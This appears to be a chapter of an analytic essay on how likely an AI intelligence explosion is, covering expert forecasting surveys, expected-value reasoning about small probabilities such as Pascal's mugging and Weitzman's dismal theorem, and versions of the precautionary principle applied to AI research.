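Thorstad's doubts about accelerating growth rest partly on *base rates*, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases. Few technologies have improved explosively, although people have expected several to do so. Suppose a historian lists 20 major technologies and finds that none improved explosively. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a short record, divides the number of successes plus one by the number of cases plus two. That gives the next technology a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5 per cent.

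The estimate depends on which past events are used for comparison. World economic growth has jumped to a much higher rate about twice in the last 10,000 years, with farming and with industry. At that frequency, the chance of another jump in any given 15 years is 0.3 per cent. No past technology could do the research needed to improve itself, so there are no cases from which to calculate a frequency for that comparison.

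The argument from *mechanism* is that AI could enlarge its own research workforce, which better chips never did. If earlier technologies didn't lead to runaway improvement because they couldn't do this, their record is weak evidence about AI. But people have often had a convincing account of why this time was different, so that record is a reason to doubt our ability to tell when an obstacle has really gone.

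I find it most sensible to start from a base rate and then ask how much more likely the new evidence would be if an explosion were coming than if it were not. That ratio matters much more than how dramatic the evidence looks. The base rate of 1 in 22 is equivalent to odds of 1 to 21. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is what we would expect before an explosion, but a growth spurt that later fades would also produce it. If the finding is twice as likely when an explosion is coming, the odds become 2 to 21, or about 9 per cent. Evidence that was ten times as likely would instead raise the probability to about 32 per cent.

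Researchers divide along these lines. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), academics explained their scepticism partly by decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. One researcher with experience at a leading laboratory instead recalled all the arguments for a slowdown that had "turned out to be false". Both groups also have incentives to believe what they do. One participant said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots, while others pointed out that laboratories have investors to impress.

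### What forecasters were asked

Only two of the 25 experts in Field and colleagues' study clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. The study is widely cited for a stronger claim. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), for example, reported that all but two of the experts thought automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.

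The interviews took place in August and September 2025. After defining an intelligence explosion, the interviewer asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?" Nobody had to give a probability. The definitions also differed somewhat, since one described merely exponential growth, which an $r$ of exactly 1 would produce, and another described explosive growth beyond our comprehension.

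Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven of them had written papers on relevant subjects, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample probably leans towards people who already found the question interesting. The study helps explain why researchers disagree, but it doesn't measure how likely they think an explosion is, so 23 out of 25 can't be read as a 92 per cent probability.

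In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, contacted people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked some of them how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 12 per cent chose "quite likely", 17 per cent "likely", 21 per cent "about even", 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely". When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023, a slim majority chose "about even" or higher.

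The question's wording makes these answers hard to use. The question is conditional on AI already doing nearly all the research, so it leaves out the first step of the chain. It is also about an argument that the feedback *could* speed up progress tenfold, which a person could think correct while doubting that the speed-up will happen.

The closest thing to a forecast of the event itself comes from METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Participants estimated the chance that *effective compute*, a measure that combines extra hardware with better algorithms, would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress would then be at least three times as fast for two years as it was over those six.

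Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent. Ten *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 per cent. The estimates were closer when both groups imagined that AI could already beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, at 20.5 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters.

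The experts and superforecasters remained very far apart on what would follow. METR also asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The experts tended to think that such an acceleration meant AI that was generally as capable as people, while the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the damage. The two groups disagreed mostly about the last step in the chain, which has little to do with computer science.

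With eight experts, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth highest answers, so one different participant could move it a lot. METR warns that the participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. A tripled pace is also much slower than what many people mean by an intelligence explosion.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers given from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

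One question used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A commercially available system had to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80 and 25 per cent chances gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039.

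Another question asked how important AI would be in 2040 on a scale that Nate Silver devised. The experts on average gave these probabilities:

| Importance of AI in 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Technology of the decade, like credit cards, or less | 30% | 34.5% |
| Technology of the century, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Technology of the millennium, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
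| Technology of the epoch, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts give AI a 35 per cent chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20 per cent chance of reaching AGI by 2039. The gap is partly because the 35 per cent is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the 20 per cent comes from medians. AI could also transform the world without meeting the strict definition of AGI behind the 20 per cent figure. Neither figure is the probability of an intelligence explosion. Silver's scale measures how much a technology matters, not how quickly it improves, and agriculture took thousands of years to transform the world.

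The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) revised its survey report after a critic found an error in how it presented a question about what the panel itself would later conclude, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is certain that 30 per cent of the panel will call progress rapid should answer "30 per cent" to such a question, even if they think rapid progress is almost impossible or almost certain. The AGI question also depends on the panel's future opinion, but there FRI explicitly asks for the chance that most members will agree.

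### Revisions since November

After METR published its findings about Anthropic, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made the most specific change. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

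The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If someone thinks the predicted outcome is 60 per cent likely on that assumption, and sees a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall probability is 45 per cent. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, so dropping this condition changes the forecast quite a bit.

Lifland and colleagues support the date with several simple extrapolations, which give results from July 2027 to mid-2028. These rely on overlapping evidence from one company, including its employees' estimates of their own productivity, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. But even the most aggressive version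 of the model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent, so this forecast comes from a small and unusual fraction of its runs. When they also required a slower pace in May, the dates moved later.

When a result differs this much from a model's prediction, the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, and treating the central estimate as fact ignores that possibility. I therefore expect the right revision to be in the same direction as theirs but smaller.

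*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) separates two conclusions that others combined. Davidson revised his views strongly towards AI automating its own research sooner, because AI already helps more, and is improving faster, than he had thought. He revised them only moderately towards an intelligence explosion once that happens, since this depends on whether the feedback would strengthen on a fixed stock of chips. In the invented chain of probabilities, METR's findings mostly raise the 40 per cent for full automation and are less relevant to the 50 and 40 per cent that follow.

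Others who follow the subject closely do not agree on 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50 per cent, though "not so far under". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this view as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom expect the danger in a few years rather than a few months.

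These revisions are not independent evidence. The forecasters read the same report, with the same passages missing, and many know each other. If METR's central estimate were too high, most of the revised forecasts would be wrong too.

### How far off forecasters have been

Some recent forecasts have been too cautious. In the spring 2026 survey, FRI's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. More than four-fifths of the rise expected by the end of December had therefore happened in under three weeks. Similarly, Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

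The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. A few months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, as he explained in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates had barely changed and that it felt "somewhat more confident". The result to which its model had given such a low probability came three months later.

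The group's dates moved years later and then back again within twelve months, which shows that the evidence constrains them only loosely. Anyone who had planned around one of these dates would have had to start again. Good forecasters do change their minds, and the group deserves credit for publishing each revision.

No forecaster has a track record on intelligence explosions, so past results don't show whether superforecasters or AI experts are more likely to be right about them. Superforecasters earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved soon enough to be scored. AI's better-than-expected benchmark results show that many people underestimated how fast it would improve at measured tasks, but they are little evidence of whether that improvement would cause a disaster or double the world's energy use.

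### When a number is not the best answer

A single probability is most useful when the event is clearly defined and has a deadline, and when forecasters can learn from earlier cases. The forecast "The best AI will complete eight-hour software tasks at 80 per cent reliability before 2029" meets these conditions quite well. A forecaster who repeatedly gives events like this a 30 per cent chance will soon find out whether about 30 per cent of them happen.

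The probability of an intelligence explosion by 2040 is better given as a wide range than as a single figure. Someone who is 75 per cent confident in models that exclude an explosion, and gives it a 20 per cent chance under the others, would put the overall probability at 5 per cent. It rises to about 50 per cent for someone who gives full automation a 90 per cent chance, and then gives 75 per cent each to returns ($r$) above 1 and to no early bottleneck. Published evidence rules out neither set of inputs. I think a figure far below 5 per cent would be hard to defend, given how much AI already contributes to its own development. A figure close to certainty would also be hard to defend while nobody has measured $r$ for AI researchers.

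The chance that the world becomes unrecognisable is even harder to estimate. METR's two groups put the probability of extreme events at 18 per cent and 0.5 per cent, even though both knew the same arguments and could imagine the same acceleration. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation use the term *deep uncertainty* for situations like this, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Averaging the two estimates would give about 9 per cent, which neither group believes. It is more informative to report both and explain that the groups disagree about how far physical barriers and human intervention would limit the effects.

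There is currently no good estimate of the probability of a plateau. None of these surveys asked for the chance of a lasting slowdown in AI capabilities. FRI's experts gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would be no more important than credit cards in 2040, but that could also happen because few organisations adopted it. Any estimate would also depend on whether "plateau" meant a stall or a slowdown. Subtracting the chance of an explosion from 100 per cent would not give the answer, because progress could continue at a steady pace and produce neither, or race ahead for a year and then stop at a limit, producing both.

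## When a small probability should change a decision

The right response to a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, what a measure against it costs and how much the measure would lower the chance.

*Expected value* combines these. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

Suppose a measure would cut the probability of the catastrophe from 4 per cent to 3.9 per cent, and that the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. The measure would reduce the expected loss from $4 trillion to $3.9 trillion, so it is worth taking if it costs less than $100 billion.

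Only the *change* in probability matters here. With $L$ for the loss, $C$ for the cost, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the probability before and after, the test is

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > C.$$

Cutting a risk from 40 per cent to 39.9 per cent is worth the same $100 billion as cutting it from 0.1 per cent to zero. If nobody can reduce a 40 per cent risk, spending money on reducing it is worth nothing, though spending money to limit the damage could still be worthwhile because that changes $L$. The size of the risk matters indirectly when a measure removes a fixed share of it. For example, a measure that removes a fortieth of the risk cuts 4 per cent to 3.9 per cent, but cuts 0.4 per cent only to 0.39 per cent, which is worth a tenth as much.

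Adding up money like this ignores risk aversion. Losing everything is much more than twice as bad as losing half, so people reasonably buy insurance even though insurers on average pay out less than they collect. Economists account for this by adding up *utility*, a measure of how much outcomes matter to people. Each extra dollar adds less utility as a person gets richer.

### Jones's estimate for AI

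*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), applies this method to the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American government agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. He also notes that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

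His model has a single period of danger, after which people either die or live out their lives. The baseline inputs are:

- AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that can be eliminated.
- An average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption.
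- Future generations count for nothing.

With these inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67. He then changes the inputs one at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 per cent | 23.2% |
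| Spending can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the part that can be eliminated | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after twenty years | 10.2% |
| Future people, as many as are alive today, also count | 29.5% |

He also runs ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

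These figures are too high for the inputs. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to measure the value of life in *years* of consumption but spending as a share of *ten years'* income, which would overstate the value of life tenfold relative to spending. With consistent units, the best amount to spend is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5 per cent. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent.

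Even with this correction, current spending may still be too low. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars reduces the risk about as efficiently as the next hundred billion, but the first projects in a neglected field may be much more effective than later ones. Spending $1 billion would cost about $3 per American, and if it lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, the reduction would be worth $100 to each of them. The newspaper DT Next puts actual spending at 0.03 per cent of what Jones said could be justified.

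*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a separate model and also reaches a very large figure. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to make AI completely safe, even if the risk is as low as LeCun thinks. No available measure would do that, and one that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth far less.

Measures that delay AI also lead to more deaths if AI would have cured diseases. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in return for 10 per cent annual growth. It is 33 per cent for people with little risk aversion, but 2 per cent or less for those with more. If AI also halved death rates, even quite risk-averse people should accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because they care about their total chance of dying, whether from AI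 or from cancer. These calculations again leave out future generations, who would never be born if humanity died out.

### A promise from a mugger

Maximising expected value leads to much stranger decisions when the probability is minute and the stakes are enormous. The best-known example is Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, which develops an idea of Yudkowsky's. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will do so is one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days against the loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

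If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more. Baumann (2009) replies in *Counting on numbers* that a promise should become less believable as it gets bigger. If every tenfold increase in the promise makes Pascal twenty times less confident, each increase halves the expected gain, and the mugger can't win by raising his offer. This discount is sensible for a mugger, who has a motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't help where the stakes depend on physics rather than on someone's promise.

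The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria with certainty or fund research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the distant future. Choosing the research no matter how tiny the chance seems fanatical. His paper *In defence of fanaticism* defines *fanaticism* as the view that for any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero and any finite value $v$, there is some finite value $V$ so large that a chance $\varepsilon$ of getting $V$, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting $v$ for certain.

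He accepts fanaticism because he thinks rejecting it is worse. One way to reject it is to put a ceiling on how valuable an outcome can be. With a ceiling, the value of saving a million people depends on how close the world is to it, which depends on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt. A donor might therefore have to consult an archaeologist before choosing a charity. She might even know that she would choose the research whatever the archaeologist told her, but still have to choose the malaria charity before hearing the answer.

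Most people find fanaticism absurd, but Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. This result weakens the intuition against fanaticism but doesn't support fanaticism itself, since the arguments for it also rely on intuitions about tiny chances and unimaginable numbers of lives.

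### Three bad options

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A chain of offers that starts with a certainty of saving one life shows why. The next offer is a 99 per cent chance of saving ten, and each later offer multiplies the lives saved by ten and the probability by 0.99. Every swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 2,300 swaps the chance of saving anyone is about one in 11 billion.

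- A *reckless* theory recommends every swap, including the last. It advises giving up any certain good, however large, for a tiny enough chance of a much larger one. Pascal loses his wallet.
- A *timid* theory recommends stopping somewhere. At that point it permits turning down an enormous increase in the number of lives saved to avoid a very slightly higher risk of saving nobody.
- A *non-transitive* theory recommends each swap but denies that the last offer is better than the first. Someone who follows it can prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, and might pay for each swap and end up back at A with less money.

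In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes stopping the mugger by treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, people will needlessly make bets that almost certainly leave them "poor and on death's door".

His rule, which ignores probabilities below a threshold, is timid. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) describes problems with it. The result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. A 1 in 500,000 chance of a fatal accident counts, but if an engineer lists four causes with a 1 in 2 million chance each, the rule ignores all four. People who follow the rule also become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both are below the threshold, no matter how many people either might kill.

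Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a better reason to ignore some tiny probabilities, because our evidence is too coarse to determine them. Pascal had no evidence that could distinguish one in 10 quadrillion from one in 10 quintillion, a thousand times less. He made up the number that his whole calculation relied on. Unlike a fixed threshold, this reason doesn't apply to a small probability that someone has measured well, such as the chance of winning a lottery.

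### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Pascal's problem came from a number he had invented, but ordinary statistical methods can produce a similar one. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed how in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009).

Let $C$ be future consumption, with today's level equal to 1. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. In a standard model it is worth $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures risk aversion. If $\eta$ is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much as it is today to people who have lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99 per cent. Let $Y = \log C$, so that ruin means a very negative $Y$. The value of an extra unit is $e^{-\eta Y}$, which grows exponentially as $Y$ falls.

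The expected value of that unit is the sum, over all possible futures, of its worth in each future times the probability of that future. If $Y$ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread $s$, the probability far from the average shrinks like $e^{-y^2/2s^2}$, where $y$ is the distance from the average. This shrinks faster than $e^{\eta y}$ grows, so the expected value is finite.

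But people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Since the true spread could be larger than the estimate, they should average over all its possible values. Averaging bell curves with different spreads gives a *Student-t distribution*, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails, meaning that extreme results are more likely. The chance of a result at least five spreads below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million if the spread is known, but about 1 in 3,700 if it is estimated from ten observations. At ten spreads, the chance rises from less than 1 in $10^{23}$ to about 1 in 1.3 million.

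In a tail like this, every doubling of the distance from the average divides the probability density by roughly the same factor but squares the value of an extra unit of consumption. The value eventually grows faster than the density falls, so the worst futures add more and more to the total, and the total is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner and postpones the point where this happens, but no finite amount of data prevents it.

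Weitzman keeps the amount society should pay finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. The minimum depends on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction, which he calls $\lambda$. With $\eta$ at 2, the minimum is $1/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 100 years of consumption, roughly the value of an individual life, the minimum is about 1 per cent of today's consumption, and if $\lambda$ is 1,000, it is about 0.1 per cent. Under the *dismal theorem*, the expected value of the extra unit grows without limit as $\lambda$ rises. Policy would then depend mostly on how people value the end of civilisation, about which they know very little.

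### The conditions it needs

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate change, thinks the theorem applies to few real problems. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he writes that it holds only if the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero and the probability of such outcomes shrinks slowly enough.

Fat tails alone aren't sufficient. In his simplified version, the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to $c^k$, and risk aversion is $\alpha$ (Weitzman's $\eta$). Expected utility is finite if

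$$k + 2 - \alpha > 0.$$

With $k = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 2.5$, the left side is 1 and the expected loss is finite. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 3.5$, the left side is −0.5 and the expected loss is infinite. Both distributions have fat tails. Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that the worst were too rare to produce an infinite expected loss at normal levels of risk aversion. This result is reassuring about wars and depressions, but less so about events with no precedent.

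He also objects to treating the harm as unlimited. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were $10^{-1,000,000}$. Societies don't behave like that and shouldn't. If the harm is limited, the expected loss is finite.

Weitzman had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone can remove the infinity by choosing a limit, but the answer then depends on the limit they choose. He and Nordhaus are both right, and Nordhaus has a useful test for how much the limit matters. Suppose planners calculate how far buildings should be from a fault, counting only earthquakes that occur at least once a century, and get 100 metres. They repeat the calculation for 1,000-year earthquakes, then 10,000-year ones. If the safe distance soon stops changing, they can ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, to 200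 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the calculation doesn't settle on a safe distance.

Nordhaus also notes that the theorem doesn't include any policies. Asteroids might make the expected loss infinite, but if no policy could stop the largest ones, those would be irrelevant to the choice between policies. An infinite expected loss is therefore not enough to justify a policy, because the policy must also reduce that loss.

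### Is an intelligence explosion a case of this kind?

A 4 per cent chance is 400 trillion times as large as Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion, and no sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude it. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely. Someone who rejects fanaticism and gives no weight to future generations can still pay a lot to reduce a risk of a few per cent. Most of the probabilities that forecasters give for a large acceleration in AI progress are at least that high.

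One person's contribution to reducing the risk can still look like a Pascal's mugging. If a $100 billion programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a $1,000 donation lowers it by about one in 100 billion. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, which few people consider a mugging even though one vote almost never decides an election. The comparison holds if the programme as a whole has an effect. If every donor kept their money because their own share was tiny, a programme they all thought worthwhile would go unfunded.

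The argument for acting on a small probability fails if nobody has good reason to believe in the total effect. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint on the grounds that everyday actions have some tiny chance of affecting humanity's future, a reason someone could give for any action.

Fire insurance is an imperfect comparison here, because insurers have records of thousands of fires and the homeowner knows that the policy will pay. There are no past intelligence explosions to count, and estimates from METR's two groups of forecasters differed at least 36-fold on the extreme events that might follow one. The effect of a measure is even harder to estimate than the risk, since a safety rule might lower the danger by making the leading laboratory more careful, or raise it by letting a less careful rival catch up.

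Uncertainty about whether a measure will lower or raise the probability sharply reduces its value. Suppose a measure is 55 per cent likely to lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points and 45 per cent likely to raise it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.01 points, so a measure that would be worth $100 billion if it were certain to lower the probability is worth $10 billion. At even odds it is worth nothing, whether the original risk was 4 or 40 per cent.

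The dismal theorem is a closer match in one respect, because the returns to research, $r$, are also a parameter that researchers have to estimate from a few noisy data sets. A small error in $r$ can change the forecast from progress that fades to progress that explodes, and averaging over the possible values of $r$ gives a fat tail for the *speed* of progress. But even if the research equation reaches infinity, the harm can't exceed the loss of everything people value, so the theorem's infinity appears only if someone treats that loss as infinite.

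Even when every possible loss is finite, the worst cases can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 3.9 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage and a 0.1 per cent chance of doing $1,000 trillion. The expected losses are $390 billion and $1 trillion respectively, so the worse outcome accounts for 72 per cent of the expected loss but only one-fortieth of the probability of damage. A measure that prevented only the milder outcome would leave most of the expected loss in place.

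The probability of an intelligence explosion is therefore high enough for an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, but the effect of most measures is too uncertain for a precise answer. It is often easier to work out how effective a measure would have to be to be worth its cost. If the possible loss is $100 trillion, a $1 billion measure has to lower the probability by one in 100,000, and a $1 trillion measure has to lower it by a full percentage point. A good security test at a laboratory might plausibly achieve the smaller reduction. To justify the $1 trillion measure by expected value, its supporters would need evidence that it removes a quarter of a 4 per cent risk. Where nobody can produce such evidence, the case for acting has to rest on a rule that doesn't use probabilities.

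## What a precautionary principle requires

A *precautionary principle* is a rule that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm isn't by itself a good reason to do nothing. People usually argue for one by pointing to past mistakes. For example, regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos while nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time scientists had proof, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

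The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural because different versions of the principle serve different purposes. Some are rules for choosing between options. Others lower the standard of evidence for taking a danger seriously, or determine who must supply that evidence. Someone can accept one version and reject the rest, so being "for" or "against" precaution in AI means little without naming a version.

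### Two official versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. According to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, Principle 15 was the first global codification of the precautionary approach. It bars governments from putting off cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment merely because they lack "full scientific certainty".

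Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration excludes only one argument for inaction, the lack of full scientific certainty. A government can follow the principle and still do nothing because every available measure costs too much or the threat isn't serious enough.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in January 1998. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* records their belief that regulation based on risk assessment had failed to protect people and nature. Under the text in IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), if an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists haven't fully established some of the causes and effects. Whoever proposes the activity "should bear the burden of proof".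 The decision process must also be open to the people affected and include consideration of all the alternatives, including no action.

Suppose a laboratory plans to let AI systems run its research with no human review, and nobody can show whether this is dangerous. If Principle 15 covered AI, a regulator couldn't reject a cost-effective safeguard just because the danger was unproven. Under the Wingspread version, the regulator should require some safeguard, and the laboratory would have to show that its plan was safe.

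Shifting the burden of proof usually means that a developer has to meet some standard of evidence before going ahead, where previously opponents had to meet one to stop it. Critics often mistake this for a demand to prove safety with absolute certainty, which nobody could do. The shift also gives companies a reason to study the dangers of their products, which they may prefer not to know about if they can carry on until someone else proves harm.

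The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They cite a judge of the International Court of Justice who argued, in a case about French nuclear tests, that the party causing a danger may hold most of the information about it. The argument fits AI research well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's pace, so outsiders could hardly prove from public records that the pace was dangerous.

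### Filling in the three parts

The philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts. The *damage condition* describes the harm, the *knowledge condition* sets how good the evidence must be, and the *remedy* is the action to take when both conditions hold.

For an intelligence explosion, the damage condition must be something people would want to prevent whatever else happened, such as permanently losing control of AI, or one group permanently escaping every check on its power. It shouldn't be the explosion itself, because years of progress in a few months could bring cures as well as weapons. It shouldn't be an unrecognisable world either, because that world might be much richer and healthier than ours.

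The knowledge condition could require only a coherent path to the damage that fits the existing evidence, and Chan and colleagues have described such a path. It could instead require a measurement showing that AI research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which nobody has. Or it could require an explosion to be under way, but that would defeat the purpose of precaution, because with progress compressed into months, the proof might arrive at about the same time as the harm. The European Environment Agency says that different purposes call for different strengths of evidence. Waiting for strong proof keeps false claims out of science textbooks, but may leave people exposed to a real danger if a regulator does it.

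The remedy can be anything from a duty to report results to a complete ban. The strictest well-known version comes from Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Applied to AI, it and the two official versions look like this:

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible harm | Full certainty isn't necessary | Don't postpone cost-effective measures for lack of proof |
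| Wingspread | Any threat to human health | Some causes and effects may be unproven | Take precautions; the laboratory must show safety |
| Taleb and colleagues | Severe harm to the public worldwide | A suspected risk | Don't go ahead without near-certainty of safety |

An objection to one row may not apply to the others.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the most influential objection to the precautionary principle. He considers a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. In *Precautions & nature*, he argues that the principle in its strongest forms is incoherent because regulation also creates possible risks, so the principle forbids the same regulation it requires.

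If a government lets laboratories automate AI research, people might lose control of the results. If it stops them, patients might die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and a less careful country might take the lead. Slowing the research carries some of each risk. A rule against every possible risk therefore forbids all three options, and anyone who claims to follow it is ignoring the risks of the option they prefer.

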